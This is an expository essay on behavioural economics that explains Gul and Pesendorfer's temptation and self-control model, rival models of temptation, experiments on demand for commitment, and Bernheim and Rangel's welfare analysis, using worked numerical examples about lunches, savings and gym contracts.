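Suppose fish has a u of 6 and a v of 2 for Beth. Offered vegetables and fish, she eats the vegetables, but resisting the fish lowers the menu's value by 2, to 8. The economist now replaces the fish with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of fish and a 10% chance of a hamburger. The chance of a hamburger is small enough that Beth still orders vegetables, but the temptation rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. The menu is now worth 7.4, 0.6 less than before. Since a 10% chance of a hamburger in place of fish adds 0.6 to the temptation, a certain hamburger would add 6, so the hamburger's v is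 2 + 6 = 8.

Gul and Pesendorfer define v in this way in their proof. They take a dish a that the person would eat and a dish b that she would resist, mix a small share δ of any other dish x into b, and see how much worse the menu becomes:

v(x) = [U({a, b}) − U({a, (1 − δ)b + δx})] / δ.

This gives the temptation of x relative to b. Most of the proof shows that the answer doesn't depend on which a, b and δ the economist uses, and that what works for two-dish menus also works for larger ones. The step to larger menus uses Set Betweenness, which implies that every finite menu is exactly as good as some pair of options on it. The pair consists of the dish she would eat and the dish that tempts her most.

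Theorem 4 shows how precisely menu choices determine u and v. It applies when u and v both distinguish between options and neither is a rescaling of the other, even in reverse. If such a person has self-control, her menu choices determine u and v except that an economist may multiply both by the same positive number and add a constant to each. It therefore makes sense to say that the utility Amy loses by resisting a hamburger is half the difference in utility between a lunch of vegetables and a lunch of hamburger. With ordinal utilities, that statement would be meaningless. The extra precision comes from the lotteries. *The Simple Theory of Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) gives an ordinal version of the model for a finite set of options.

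### What an observer of lunches can learn

At lunchtime the menu is fixed, so the formula subtracts the same amount, the v of the most tempting dish, whatever she orders. This subtraction doesn't affect which order is best, so she picks the dish with the highest u + v. Each dish has the same u + v on every menu, so her choices satisfy WARP and look perfectly consistent to an observer who sees only her lunches.

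He can even fit a utility function to her lunches that predicts every one of them. But that function is u + v, and he cannot separate u from v using her lunches alone. Unlike Amy and Beth, Clara and Dora are never tempted. Clara values vegetables at 10 and a hamburger at 7, while Dora values vegetables at 10 and a hamburger at 12.

| | Eats from the mixed menu | {vegetables} | {vegetables, hamburger} | {hamburger} |
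|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Vegetables | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Clara | Vegetables | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Beth | Hamburger | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Dora | Hamburger | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Amy orders the same lunches as Clara, and Beth orders the same lunches as Dora. This would remain true if a waiter offered them lotteries over the two dishes. The observer's mistake about Amy is fairly mild, since he correctly infers that she would rather eat vegetables but thinks the hamburger on the menu does her no harm. He gets Beth's ranking of the dishes wrong, so he would expect her to avoid the meatless restaurant, but she would go out of her way to eat there.

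*Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer's (2011) survey of this literature, makes the same point about someone trying to eat fewer calories. At the table he chooses like a man who enjoys rich food, and only his avoidance of menus with rich food shows that he is not. By watching a thousand more of his lunches, an observer could estimate u + v more accurately but would learn nothing more about u.

### Why her lunches are consistent

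It may seem obvious that someone with Amy's menu ranking will maximise u + v at lunchtime, but the ranking covers only what she chooses in the morning. To connect the two, Gul and Pesendorfer extend her preferences to pairs of a menu and a dish, such as eating vegetables when a hamburger was available. They assume that:

- with the dish she eats held fixed, removing other dishes never makes her worse off;
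- if a hamburger tempts her away from vegetables, vegetables do not tempt her away from a hamburger; and
- a new dish makes her worse off only if it is more tempting than everything already on the menu.

Theorem 7 shows that her lunchtime choices maximise u + v if these assumptions hold, her ranking of menus has the form in Theorem 1, and some technical conditions are met. One of those conditions is that the worst dish by her commitment ranking, such as rotten fish, does not tempt her.

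The three assumptions about temptation make her lunch choices consistent only if independence also holds. For example, a woman might find hunger harder to bear over a plate of vegetables than over a plate of fish. By her commitment ranking, vegetables are worth 10, fish 7 and a hamburger 1. Their temptation levels are 1, 2 and 5. Each unit of temptation that she resists lowers her utility by 2 if she is eating vegetables but only by 1 if she is eating fish.

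When she is offered vegetables and fish, she gets 10 − 2 × (2 − 1) = 8 from the vegetables and 7 from the fish, so she eats the vegetables. If the kitchen adds a hamburger, she gets 10 − 2 × (5 − 1) = 2 from the vegetables, 7 − (5 − 2) = 4 from the fish, and 1 from the hamburger, so she eats the fish. Adding a hamburger she does not eat changes her choice between the other two dishes, which violates WARP.

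Gul and Pesendorfer give a general formula for people like her, which satisfies all their assumptions about temptation but can violate independence. For Amy and Beth, by contrast, a hamburger on the menu lowers the value of every other dish by the same amount, so it can't change how they rank those dishes. The model therefore assumes that tempted people choose consistently, and some may well not do so in practice. But even if someone's lunches satisfy WARP, an observer can't conclude that nothing tempts her.

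The additive form has another consequence, which Dean summarises as "Self Control is Linear". If someone can resist fish in favour of vegetables, and a hamburger in favour of fish, they must also be able to resist a hamburger in favour of vegetables. A person who can manage the first two acts of restraint but not the third does not fit the model.

### People who misjudge themselves

Menu choices reveal temptation only if the person anticipates it. Lipman and Pesendorfer state this as an axiom of sophistication. If she strictly prefers a menu with a dish added to the same menu without it, she must be willing to choose that dish at lunchtime. Someone who books a restaurant for its salads and always eats the hamburger violates the axiom.

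A person who misjudges how strongly she will be tempted can make things worse by trying to commit herself. In an example from Dean, a salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 1 and a v of 9, but the diner thinks the burger's v is only 5. Someone offers her a contract under which she pays $2 if she eats the burger, which lowers the burger's u and v by 2 each.

She reasons that without the contract she would eat the burger, since its total of 1 + 5 = 6 is more than the salad's 5. With the contract, the burger's total would be −1 + 3 = 2, so she expects to eat the salad. Resisting the burger would take 3 away from the salad's 5, so the menu with the contract is worth 2 to her. The menu without it is worth only 1, so she signs. At lunchtime the burger's true total is −1 + 7 = 6, which still beats the salad's 5. She eats the burger and pays the $2, which leaves her with −1 on her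 commitment ranking instead of the 1 she would have had without the contract.

An economist who took her signature as proof that the contract was good for her would be wrong. If he saw only the signature, he would be misled as badly as the observer who sees only lunches. He could discover the mistake by comparing her choice of menu with what she later ate, which is another reason to look at both.

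### Temptation that nobody resists

Continuity excluded the woman who has no trouble with a 150-gram hamburger and always eats a larger one. Gul and Pesendorfer bring her back in Theorem 3, which replaces continuity with a weaker axiom. The axioms then allow one more kind of person, who ranks menus by

U(A) = max over x in A of u(x), subject to v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A.

She always eats the most tempting dish. If two dishes tie for most tempting, she eats the one with the higher u. She knows this in the morning, so she judges each menu by the commitment utility of the dish she will eat.

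This overwhelming temptation is the limit of the ordinary model as v becomes large compared with u. Beth gives in to the hamburger but resists the fish. If every dish tempted her ten times as much, fish would have a v of 20 and a total of 26, and she would give in to that too. Once temptation is overwhelming, a person's choices at lunch reveal v, but they reveal something about u only when dishes tie in v. An economist can also multiply v by 100 and leave u unchanged without affecting any prediction, so comparing the size of her temptation with her commitment utility no longer makes sense.

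The model compares people who have some self-control in two ways. One person has a greater preference for commitment than another if she would benefit from a smaller menu whenever the other would. This happens when her commitment and temptation rankings are further apart than the other's (Theorem 8). One person has more self-control than another if she resists temptation at every menu where the other does. This happens when her lunchtime ranking, u + v, and her temptation ranking are further apart than the other's (Theorem 9).

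Self-control and the preference for smaller menus can vary separately. Suppose a medicine halves Beth's temptations, so that vegetables, fish and a hamburger have a v of 0, 1 and 4. Their totals are now 10, 7 and 8, and she eats the vegetables whenever they are available. She has more self-control, but she would still prefer a smaller menu in exactly the same cases, because the order of the dishes in each of her two rankings has not changed.

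Dean points out that the model cannot distinguish whether the medicine weakened her cravings or strengthened her will. Two people with the same u and the same v cannot differ in willpower, because v measures both how strongly a dish tempts someone and how hard it is to resist. This may not matter for predicting which menus and meals people choose, but it would matter to a doctor choosing between an appetite suppressant and a course in self-discipline.

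### Strotz's changing selves

The older explanation for why people restrict their own choices is that their tastes change. Shefrin (2025) gives the example of someone who puts a task off until tomorrow, then puts it off again the next day. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) models such a person as having different preferences at different times. If she understands this, she chooses the best plan among those her later selves will carry out. On this account, the woman in the lunch case wants vegetables in the morning but will want a hamburger at noon, so her morning self books the meatless restaurant.

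A woman who faces overwhelming temptation behaves as Strotz's model predicts. The two models make different predictions only about people with some self-control, like Amy. In Strotz's model, commitment is useful only if it changes what the person later does. Amy would have eaten vegetables anyway, so she should have no reason to avoid having the hamburger as an option.

Choices about money give a clearer test. Suppose a man will soon choose between £100 at once and £110 later. Using utilities from Lipman and Pesendorfer, let u be the total he receives and v be some fraction of what he can have at once. If the fraction is a half, u + v is 150 for the £100 and 110 for the £110, so he takes the £100. Having the choice is then worth only 100 to him, so he would give up as much as £10 of the later payment to commit himself to waiting. If the fraction is a twentieth, u + v is only 105 for the £100,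 so he waits for the £110. But resisting the £100 lowers his utility by 5, so he would still give up as much as £5 to have the decision made in advance. In Strotz's model, a man who is going to wait would pay nothing for this. Experimenters have since looked for people who will pay to remove temptations they expect to resist.

Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same reasoning to savings. If a saver's tastes change, she values a locked account more than an ordinary one only if she would sometimes have spent the money otherwise. If she has self-control, she may accept a lower return on the locked account even though she would never have touched the money. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) argue that in finite settings their approach covers all the behaviour that models of changing preferences can produce, and also allows for self-control.

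The models also differ on who gains when an option is removed. In Strotz's model, removing the hamburger helps the morning self and hurts the noon self, so an economist who requires that no self lose cannot call it an improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model there is only one self, whose preferences do not change between morning and noon. Even while Beth is eating the hamburger, she would rather be eating vegetables at a place with no hamburgers. Taking the hamburger off the menu raises her utility from 4 to 10 and Amy's from 7 to 10, which is an improvement because nobody loses.

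This conclusion depends on how we describe Beth at noon, and her choices don't settle that. She can't choose a different restaurant once the food is in front of her, so nobody can observe whether she still wishes she had. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that, for a woman who always gives in, their model and Strotz's have the same testable implications. By the standard of their later essay on mindless economics, a difference between two such theories is vacuous. Yet their model implies that closing the hamburger stand would clearly help her, while Strotz's implies that it would help one of her selves at the expense of another. Amy's behaviour gives some support to the single self, because changing tastes cannot explain why she would pay to avoid a dish she was never going to eat. Bernheim, however, disputes the welfare conclusion.

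The names of the two rankings can also make the conclusion look more secure than it is, because "temptation" suggests something bad. In the model, a temptation is only something a person would rather not have on the menu. Lipman and Pesendorfer mention people who give money when they meet a beggar but cross the street to avoid meeting one. A man like this prefers the menu {keep the money} to {keep the money, give some away}, so generosity is his temptation and his commitment ranking is the selfish one. The formula fits him as well as it fits Beth. But few people would say that he is clearly right to cross the street, and whether u should have authority over v is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

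### More choices, not a different kind of evidence

The model shows that lunch choices can be badly misleading about what people want, but the evidence that corrects the mistake, Beth's booking at the meatless restaurant, is also a choice. The strict form of the evidence claim is therefore compatible with the model, provided that choices of menus count as evidence. So is a version of the definition claim, on which a preference is a pattern in choices of both menus and dishes. The model is incompatible with the assumption that choices made at the moment of consumption are enough.

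Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, explains why economists prefer this evidence to other signs of temptation. Smoking or taking drugs doesn't prove that someone lacks self-control, because some smokers may enjoy smoking more than it harms them, and a person with a week to live may have no reason to refuse heroin. People can say they want to stop without meaning it. Those who repeatedly give up smoking and start again may simply have changed their tastes. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him, or a drinker who asks for a drug that will make him violently ill if he drinks, provides stronger evidence, because a person who was happy with how much he gambled or drank would have no reason to make such a request.

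Such acts are much rarer than meals. To measure u and v exactly, an economist would need to see Amy choose among menus of lotteries, which hardly anyone does outside a laboratory. Many people never get to choose a menu. If Beth works in a factory with one canteen, an economist can learn from the till records that she buys hamburgers, but has no record that she would have booked a meatless restaurant if she could.

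## Rival models of temptation and the experimental evidence

Even people who can choose their menus may not fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model. The model assumes that each person has a single temptation ranking, knows it in advance, and chooses her menu before any temptation begins. Other economists have dropped each of these assumptions. Experimenters have offered people real menus, locked savings accounts and gym contracts to see who wants fewer options and why.

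### Broccoli, cake and potato chips

In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a dieter wants to eat broccoli but is tempted by chocolate cake and potato chips. Adding either snack to the menu makes it worse for her, and adding both makes it worse still. Set Betweenness rules out this ranking because the full menu combines {broccoli, cake} with {broccoli, chips}, and under the axiom a combined menu can't be worse than both of its parts.

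Her ranking makes sense if she doesn't know what she will crave. Suppose she craves salt on half of all days and sugar on the other half.

| | u | v on a salty day | v on a sweet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If the menu offers broccoli and cake, she eats the broccoli without effort on salty days, when the menu is worth 3. On sweet days the cake's total of 6 beats the broccoli's 5, so she eats the cake and gets 0. The menu is worth 1.5 on average, and so is a menu with broccoli and chips. If the menu offers broccoli and both snacks, one snack always matches her craving, so she gives in every day and the menu is worth 0.

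She would have the same ranking if she felt both cravings every day and had to resist each separately. The broccoli's total would then be 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, against 6 for either snack, so she would always eat broccoli. But adding one snack would lower the menu's value from 3 to −1, and adding both would lower it to −5. Dekel and colleagues point out that, oddly, a woman in this version who gives in and eats the cake still suffers the full strain of resisting the chips. An observer could tell the two explanations apart by watching her meals, since she would eat snacks only under the first.

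In their other example, the dieter is glad to find low-fat frozen yogurt on a menu that already has broccoli and ice cream, because on a bad day she can eat the yogurt instead of the ice cream. She also prefers a menu of broccoli and yogurt to one with only yogurt. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't accommodate both preferences. If adding broccoli improves the yogurt menu, the model implies that she will always choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt to a menu that has broccoli could only tempt her.

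Dekel and colleagues replace Set Betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first requires every menu to contain an option that the person would like committing to at least as much as keeping the whole menu. The second requires, roughly, that she sometimes choose an option if adding it improves the menu. With some technical conditions, these axioms describe a person who faces various combinations of temptations, each with some probability, but has a single commitment ranking. They still exclude the man who wants to be able to buy a car if he wins the lottery, because he values flexibility for its own sake.

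The more general model matters for policy because most real commitments affect more than the temptation they target. Someone who locks away her savings to stop herself overspending may find it easier to give in to another temptation, putting off repairs to her roof.

### Tempting menus

*Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* (Noor 2005) questions whether people are free of temptation when they choose a menu. A dieter may know that he would be better off at a restaurant that serves only salad and still book the one with burgers, because tonight's burger already tempts him. An observer using Gul and Pesendorfer's method would see no preference for commitment and conclude that burgers don't tempt him. Gul and Pesendorfer were aware that they assumed temptation starts later. Noor quotes them as calling the time of the menu choice "special" because it comes before the experience of temptation.

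If Noor is right, avoiding a menu is still good evidence of temptation, but people who don't avoid it may be tempted too. He gives the example of alcoholics who say they want a drug that makes drinking unpleasant and then don't take it. On Noor's account, the prospect of drinking later may tempt them now, so the people with the worst problem may be the least willing to commit.

Noor proposes using delayed choices instead. In typical experiments, people choose $20 now over $30 in a month, but prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one month. He infers that distant temptations are easier to resist. An economist could therefore learn how a person would rank two options without temptation by delaying both until the person's choices stop changing.

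One advantage of this method is that it uses choices people make while tempted. But it needs its own assumption about why delay changes the choice. A man may take $20 today because he doubts that the experimenter will still be there in a month. If he has to wait at least a month for either payment, that doubt affects both, and he may switch to the $30 even if temptation played no part in either choice.

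### Present bias

The most popular model of such reversals is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also known as the β, δ model. It values a stream of utilities, starting today, at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is today's utility and u₁ is utility one period later. The discount factor δ reduces the weight on utility with each further period of waiting. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight on all future utility, which economists call present bias.

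Suppose a man has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, and his utility is the number of dollars he receives. Then $20 today is worth 20 to him and $30 in a month is worth 18, so he takes the $20. If he must wait one month for the $20 and two for the $30, the $20 is worth 12 and the $30 is worth 18, so he plans to wait for the $30. A month later he faces the first choice again and takes the $20.

Whether he wants to commit depends on what he expects to do. Economists write β̃ for the β he believes he will have. If β̃ is 0.6, he foresees the switch and would like to prevent it. If β̃ is 0.8, he expects to value the $30 at $24 when the time comes, so he thinks he will wait and sees no reason to bind himself. He is wrong, but his choice of contract would not reveal the mistake.

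A man who correctly predicts his own behaviour is an example of Strotz's changing tastes, so this model can't account for Amy either.

### Limited willpower

Other models treat willpower as a limited stock. In one by Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Emre Ozdenoren, a person can resist a temptation at no cost as long as it isn't too strong. She picks the dish x with the highest u among those that satisfy

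max over y in A of v(y) − v(x) ≤ w,

where w is her willpower.

In Beth's earlier example, vegetables have a u of 10 and a v of 0, fish has 6 and 2, and a hamburger has 4 and 8. If her willpower is 6, she eats the vegetables when offered vegetables and fish. When offered all three dishes, she can't manage the vegetables, because the hamburger is 8 units more tempting. The hamburger is only 6 units more tempting than the fish, so she eats the fish as a compromise. These choices violate WARP, which Gul and Pesendorfer's model does not allow.

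Because resisting temptation doesn't make the diner worse off, she would pay to remove a dish only if that changed what she ate. If the menu had vegetables, fish and a hamburger, she would pay to remove the hamburger, because she would then have enough willpower to choose the vegetables. If it had only vegetables and fish, she would pay nothing to remove the fish, because she would eat the vegetables anyway. To test the model, an economist needs both her ranking of menus and her later choices from them. Even then, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the economist couldn't tell stronger willpower from weaker cravings, because doubling her willpower, w, has the same effect as halving the strength of every craving, v.

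### Paying not to read a story

To find people like Amy, an experimenter has to see someone ask for a smaller menu, receive the larger one anyway, and resist its temptation. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) arranged this with 120 subjects in a laboratory at New York University.

Subjects each wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own lives. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised. For up to an hour, the subjects then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, at random moments, they had to give the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

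Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and the freedom to decide during the task. Half the time, the computer let a subject decide during the task regardless of his ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for the ones he had ranked higher. Subjects therefore had a reason to rank honestly, and Toussaert could observe the choices of those who had not wanted the freedom to decide during the task.

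Amy's pattern was the most common. Forty-three subjects, or 36 percent, ranked no access first, freedom second and certain access last, whereas random rankings would have produced this order about 8 percent of the time. Only three subjects ranked the options as someone who expects to give in would, with freedom no better than certain access. Twenty-seven of the 43 ended up with the freedom to read the story, and only one of them read it.

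Menu rankings alone could not rule out a person who feels temptation only some of the time and always gives in when she does. But if each of the 27 had an even chance of giving in, about 13 would have read the story. Toussaert also paid subjects for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do. Only one of the 43 guessed that this person would read the story.

The 43 may include some people who did not mind which menu they got, since the ranking gave subjects no strict reason to report a tie. Toussaert therefore asked them to give up as much as 50 cents, or do as many as ten extra minutes of the task, to get a better-ranked menu. Eighteen of the 43 would not give up anything to lose access to the story. When she reclassified everyone by what they would give up, the share with Amy's pattern fell to 23 percent.

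A more serious doubt is whether the story tempted them. Twenty of the 43 said they had no real interest in it. They would pay 7 cents on average to have it removed, compared with 20 cents for those who were interested. Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts this difference, since people should pay more to avoid a stronger temptation. But many of the people who fit the pattern seem to have had little to resist, and some may have just wanted a screen without distractions.

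Toussaert tested whether exercising self-control made subjects do worse at their task. Among those with no access to the story, 52 percent answered all five questions correctly, compared with 32 percent of those who were free to read it. The two groups were not quite comparable, because subjects who wanted no access were more likely to be denied it and also tended to do better. After she allowed for this, the gap was still about 19 percentage points, but the statistical evidence for it was weak. If the gap is real, resisting the story reduced people's concentration, a concrete form of what the model represents as lost utility.

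### A savings account with a lock

Laboratory experiments use small temptations and last only two hours. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested demand for commitment over a year, with people's own savings. They worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients, and then offered a new account to 710 of them, chosen at random.

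A client who opened the account could not withdraw money until she reached a date or savings total she had chosen, except in an emergency such as illness or a death in the family. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so accepting the restriction brought no financial benefit. Even so, 202 clients, or 28 percent, opened one. Nearly half were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta.

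After twelve months, average savings had risen 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. That was 81 percent of what clients had held at the start, and the average includes the majority who turned the account down. This is strong evidence that the offer changed behaviour. But clients who opened the account were also encouraged to write down a savings goal, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the money may explain part of the increase. The figure also covers only bank savings, so some of the money may have come from cash kept at home.

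The survey had asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. Women whose answers showed a reversal like the one with $20 and $30 were more likely to open the account. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant. This helps to interpret the reversals, because temptation and present bias both give people a reason to lock up their money, while uncertainty about the future and careless survey answers do not.

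Demand for the locked savings account doesn't show which of the two models is right, because a client who would have spent the money and a client who would have left it alone, but with constant effort, could both want the lock. Ashraf and colleagues claim support for "both (or either)" of the models. The rise in savings suggests that at least some clients would have spent the money, since the lock would not have changed what the others saved.

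Commitment can also leave people worse off. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for falling behind. The plans raised average savings considerably, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behavior.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

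If people sign up for commitment because they understand their own weakness, they should not sign up for its opposite. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022) on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if she went to the gym a minimum number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only financial effect is to penalize her for missing the minimum.

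Sixty-four percent of members accepted the contract when the minimum was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16. Economists in most earlier studies would have taken such figures as a sign that people know they have a self-control problem. But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Nearly half of the members who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted the contract to go less often with the same threshold.

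Wanting to exercise more can't explain why people choose both a contract with a minimum number of visits and one with a maximum. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, and that others like to say yes or feel they should. Members probably didn't misread the contracts. Those who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the minimum and less likely to stay under the maximum, so they understood the difference. Nearly all of them also passed an attention check.

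Random mistakes do not cancel out when the question is yes or no. Suppose only 5 percent of people want a contract, and everyone picks the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Then 4.5 percent will accept it because they want it and 9.5 percent will accept it by mistake, so measured demand will be 14 percent.

The researchers therefore used a second measure that lets mistakes in either direction average out. They asked members how much a payment of $1 per visit would be worth to them. On average, members expected to make about 13 visits with the payment but valued it at $18.30. Someone who only wanted the money should value it at about $13, so the extra $5 suggests that members wanted an incentive to visit more. Some of that extra value could again reflect a wish to please. When the researchers looked only at increases beyond the first dollar per visit, members would pay about $1.78 for each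 extra visit they expected an incentive to produce.

So on average, members wanted help to exercise more. But those who wanted it most by this measure were hardly more likely to accept a contract. The researchers also showed some members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This raised the amount members would pay for a push, but made them 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract to exercise more.

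The drop makes sense if members realize they might miss the target. The contract costs a member $4 on average if she is 95 percent sure of reaching the target, but $32 if she is only 60 percent sure, which is a lot to pay for extra motivation. A person who knows herself well may therefore refuse a contract that a more confident person accepts. Of the members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35 percent failed to reach the target.

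These results come from one gym, and the contracts put the researchers' money at stake, not the members'. Just over half of those who accepted a contract to go more often refused the matching one to go less often, so their choices could reflect a real wish to commit. But even this group did not value being pushed to go more often any more than other members did, so excluding the people who accepted both contracts did not make the contracts a good measure of self-control problems.

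### How common is the demand for commitment?

Demand for commitment depends heavily on price. When participants in commitment studies did not have to risk their own money, between 36 and 73 percent accepted contracts with penalties, according to Carrera and colleagues. Toussaert cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 percent of subjects wanted commitment when it was free, and almost nobody wanted it for 25 cents. That drop could reflect a real but mild preference for commitment, or near-indifference among people who chose it because the experimenter had offered it.

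Outside experiments, formal commitment devices are rare. The lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control: Evidence and Applications* describe the field evidence as "arguably not much" and note that behavioural economists created most of the formal devices. But Ashraf and colleagues report that some banks in Mindanao already offered locked boxes to which only the bank had the key, and that Americans in the early twentieth century joined Christmas clubs, which held them to a schedule of deposits and limited their withdrawals. The Philippine account is the best evidence here that people will make a sacrifice for commitment, since they gave up access to their savings for no extra interest.

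Low take-up of commitment contracts doesn't show that self-control problems are rare, either. People who overestimate their willpower see no need for commitment, and if Noor is right, temptation stops some who do see the need from committing. So the share of people who accept a contract can be higher or lower than the share who would benefit from one.

The experiments help less in choosing between the models. Of the three main experiments, only Toussaert's separates costly resistance from present bias, and it favours costly resistance by 43 subjects to 3. But at least 49 of her 120 subjects (41 percent) gave rankings that violate Set Betweenness. Most of them preferred the freedom to decide later over either fixed option, which Dekel and colleagues' more general model also rules out. When Toussaert reclassified subjects by what they would pay, at least 25 percent still violated Set Betweenness.

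The gym results fit present bias better. Members who received no payment for attending forecast an average of 11.5 visits but made only 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55 and β̃ of 0.84, so members were aware of only part of their present bias. Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes that people predict their own choices correctly, and nearly all of Toussaert's 27 did. Toussaert suggests that the setting may explain the difference. Her subjects predicted their behaviour less than two hours ahead in a room with one distraction, while gym members predicted their attendance over a month of ordinary life.

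None of these experiments tested independence, the axiom Gul and Pesendorfer need to measure temptation on a numerical scale. Toussaert's rankings show that some people will pay to avoid an option they then resist, but not that halving the chance of having the option would halve the burden of resisting it.

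## Judging welfare when a person's choices conflict

Suppose Beth books a meatless restaurant in the morning but would order a hamburger at noon if she could. An official deciding whether to close the hamburger stand for her sake would reach opposite conclusions depending on which choice he relied on. Gul and Pesendorfer reconcile the two choices by letting Beth's utility depend on the options she has as well as what she eats, so that closing the stand helps her. But if well-being can depend on the options a person has, choices may not reveal it at all, even when they never conflict.

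### The man who always shares

Bernheim shows this with a formula modelled on Gul and Pesendorfer's. A man can split a prize fairly with a partner or keep all of it, and he feels guilty if he passes over a more virtuous option than the one he picks. His well-being from picking x is

f(x) − α[max over y in the menu of g(y) − g(x)].

Here f measures how good the outcome is for him apart from any guilt, g measures how virtuous the outcome is, and α is the strength of his guilt. Suppose the unfair split has f = 10 and g = 0, the fair split has f = 6 and g = 1, and α = 100.

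| | Fair split | Unfair split |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses between the two | 6 − 100 × 0 = 6 | 10 − 100 × 1 = −90 |
| Someone else imposes it | 6 | 10 |

He always picks the fair split, yet he would be better off by 4 if someone else imposed the unfair one, because he would then have no fairer option to pass over.

An economist might try to discover this by letting him hand the decision to a friend who will certainly give him everything. But he refuses, because he could still have had the fair split, so handing over the decision would make him just as guilty. A second man, for whom the fair split has an f of 10 and the unfair split an f of 6, makes the same choices in every situation, although he would be worse off with the whole prize. Any two values of f that differ by less than 100 lead to the same choices. These choices satisfy WARP, but an observer can learn nothing from them about f,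 which alone determines how well off the man is.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has the same form, with u in place of f and v in place of αg. But in their model the man would choose in advance the menu with only the unfair split, which is worth 10 to him, over the menu with both splits, which is worth 6, and that choice would reveal f. The models differ because Gul and Pesendorfer assume that he feels no guilt when he turns down the larger menu. Similarly, Amy's booking shows that she would rather book the meatless restaurant than the ordinary one. To conclude that she gains 3 when an official closes the hamburger stand, an economist has to assume that she doesn't care who took the hamburger away.

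Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) prove in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that observing earlier choices does not remove the need for such an assumption. Suppose a woman chooses a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and each stage can bring its own feelings. An economist finds utilities that fit all her choices. If he adds 5 to the utility of eating a hamburger and subtracts 5 from her feelings at the last stage where she could have avoided it, the new utilities fit equally well. The extra 5 matters only if someone serves her a hamburger without asking, and then she makes no choice for him to observe. He can rule out the new utilities by assuming that the earliest stage brings no feelings, but he cannot test that assumption with the same choices.

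### Following the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge a person's welfare directly by their choices, rather than trying to infer the preferences behind them. They accept that welfare cannot be judged this way where the choices conflict.

Their method first separates the options from the circumstances in which a person chooses. An ancillary condition is a feature of the choice situation that may change what she picks, but that an official ignores when judging the result. Examples are the time of the choice, the wording of a form, and which option she gets if she does nothing. For the man who joins the pension plan in January and refuses it in December, the month is an ancillary condition.

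Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by imagining that an official chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if the official picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses has no meaning once the official is choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the option, since eating a hamburger when hungry is a different experience from eating it when full. A woman who chooses her lunch in the morning or at noon eats at noon either way, so both choices are between the same two meals. Other economists may draw the line elsewhere, though not so finely that no option ever appears twice.

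The welfare-relevant domain is the set of choice situations from which the official takes guidance. Within it, Bernheim and Rangel define a relation P*:

x P* y if she never chooses y when x is available.

They then say that she unambiguously chooses x over y, and that x is better for her.

P* has no cycles, however erratic her choices are. Suppose soup P* salad, salad P* pasta and pasta P* soup. Then she never picks salad when soup is available, pasta when salad is available, or soup when pasta is available, so she can't pick anything from a menu with all three. But she has to pick something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. The proof assumes that the domain includes the menu with all three dishes.

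P* need not be transitive, though. If she picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, but picks soup when all three are available, then soup P* salad and salad P* pasta. Soup and pasta remain unranked, because she has picked each when the other was available. An official can still use these rankings because they don't form a cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* contains every ranking that overrules none of a person's choices, so no other relation can rank more options without overruling one. For example, if she picked pasta over soup, an official who ranked soup above pasta would be saying that she chose badly.

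Conflicting choices can still set useful limits on what something is worth to a person. In a later paper, Bernheim imagines someone who will accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed. An official can conclude that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. If framing hardly affects her answers, the limits will be close together, and the official will reach almost the same conclusion as he would using standard welfare economics.

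None of this solves the problem of the man who always shares. He never picks the unfair split when the fair one is available, so the official concludes that the fair split is better for him, although he would be happier with the unfair one. Bernheim and Rangel can accept this because they define welfare by choice and do not claim to measure well-being. But an official who defers to choices as good proxies for well-being would be misled in this case.

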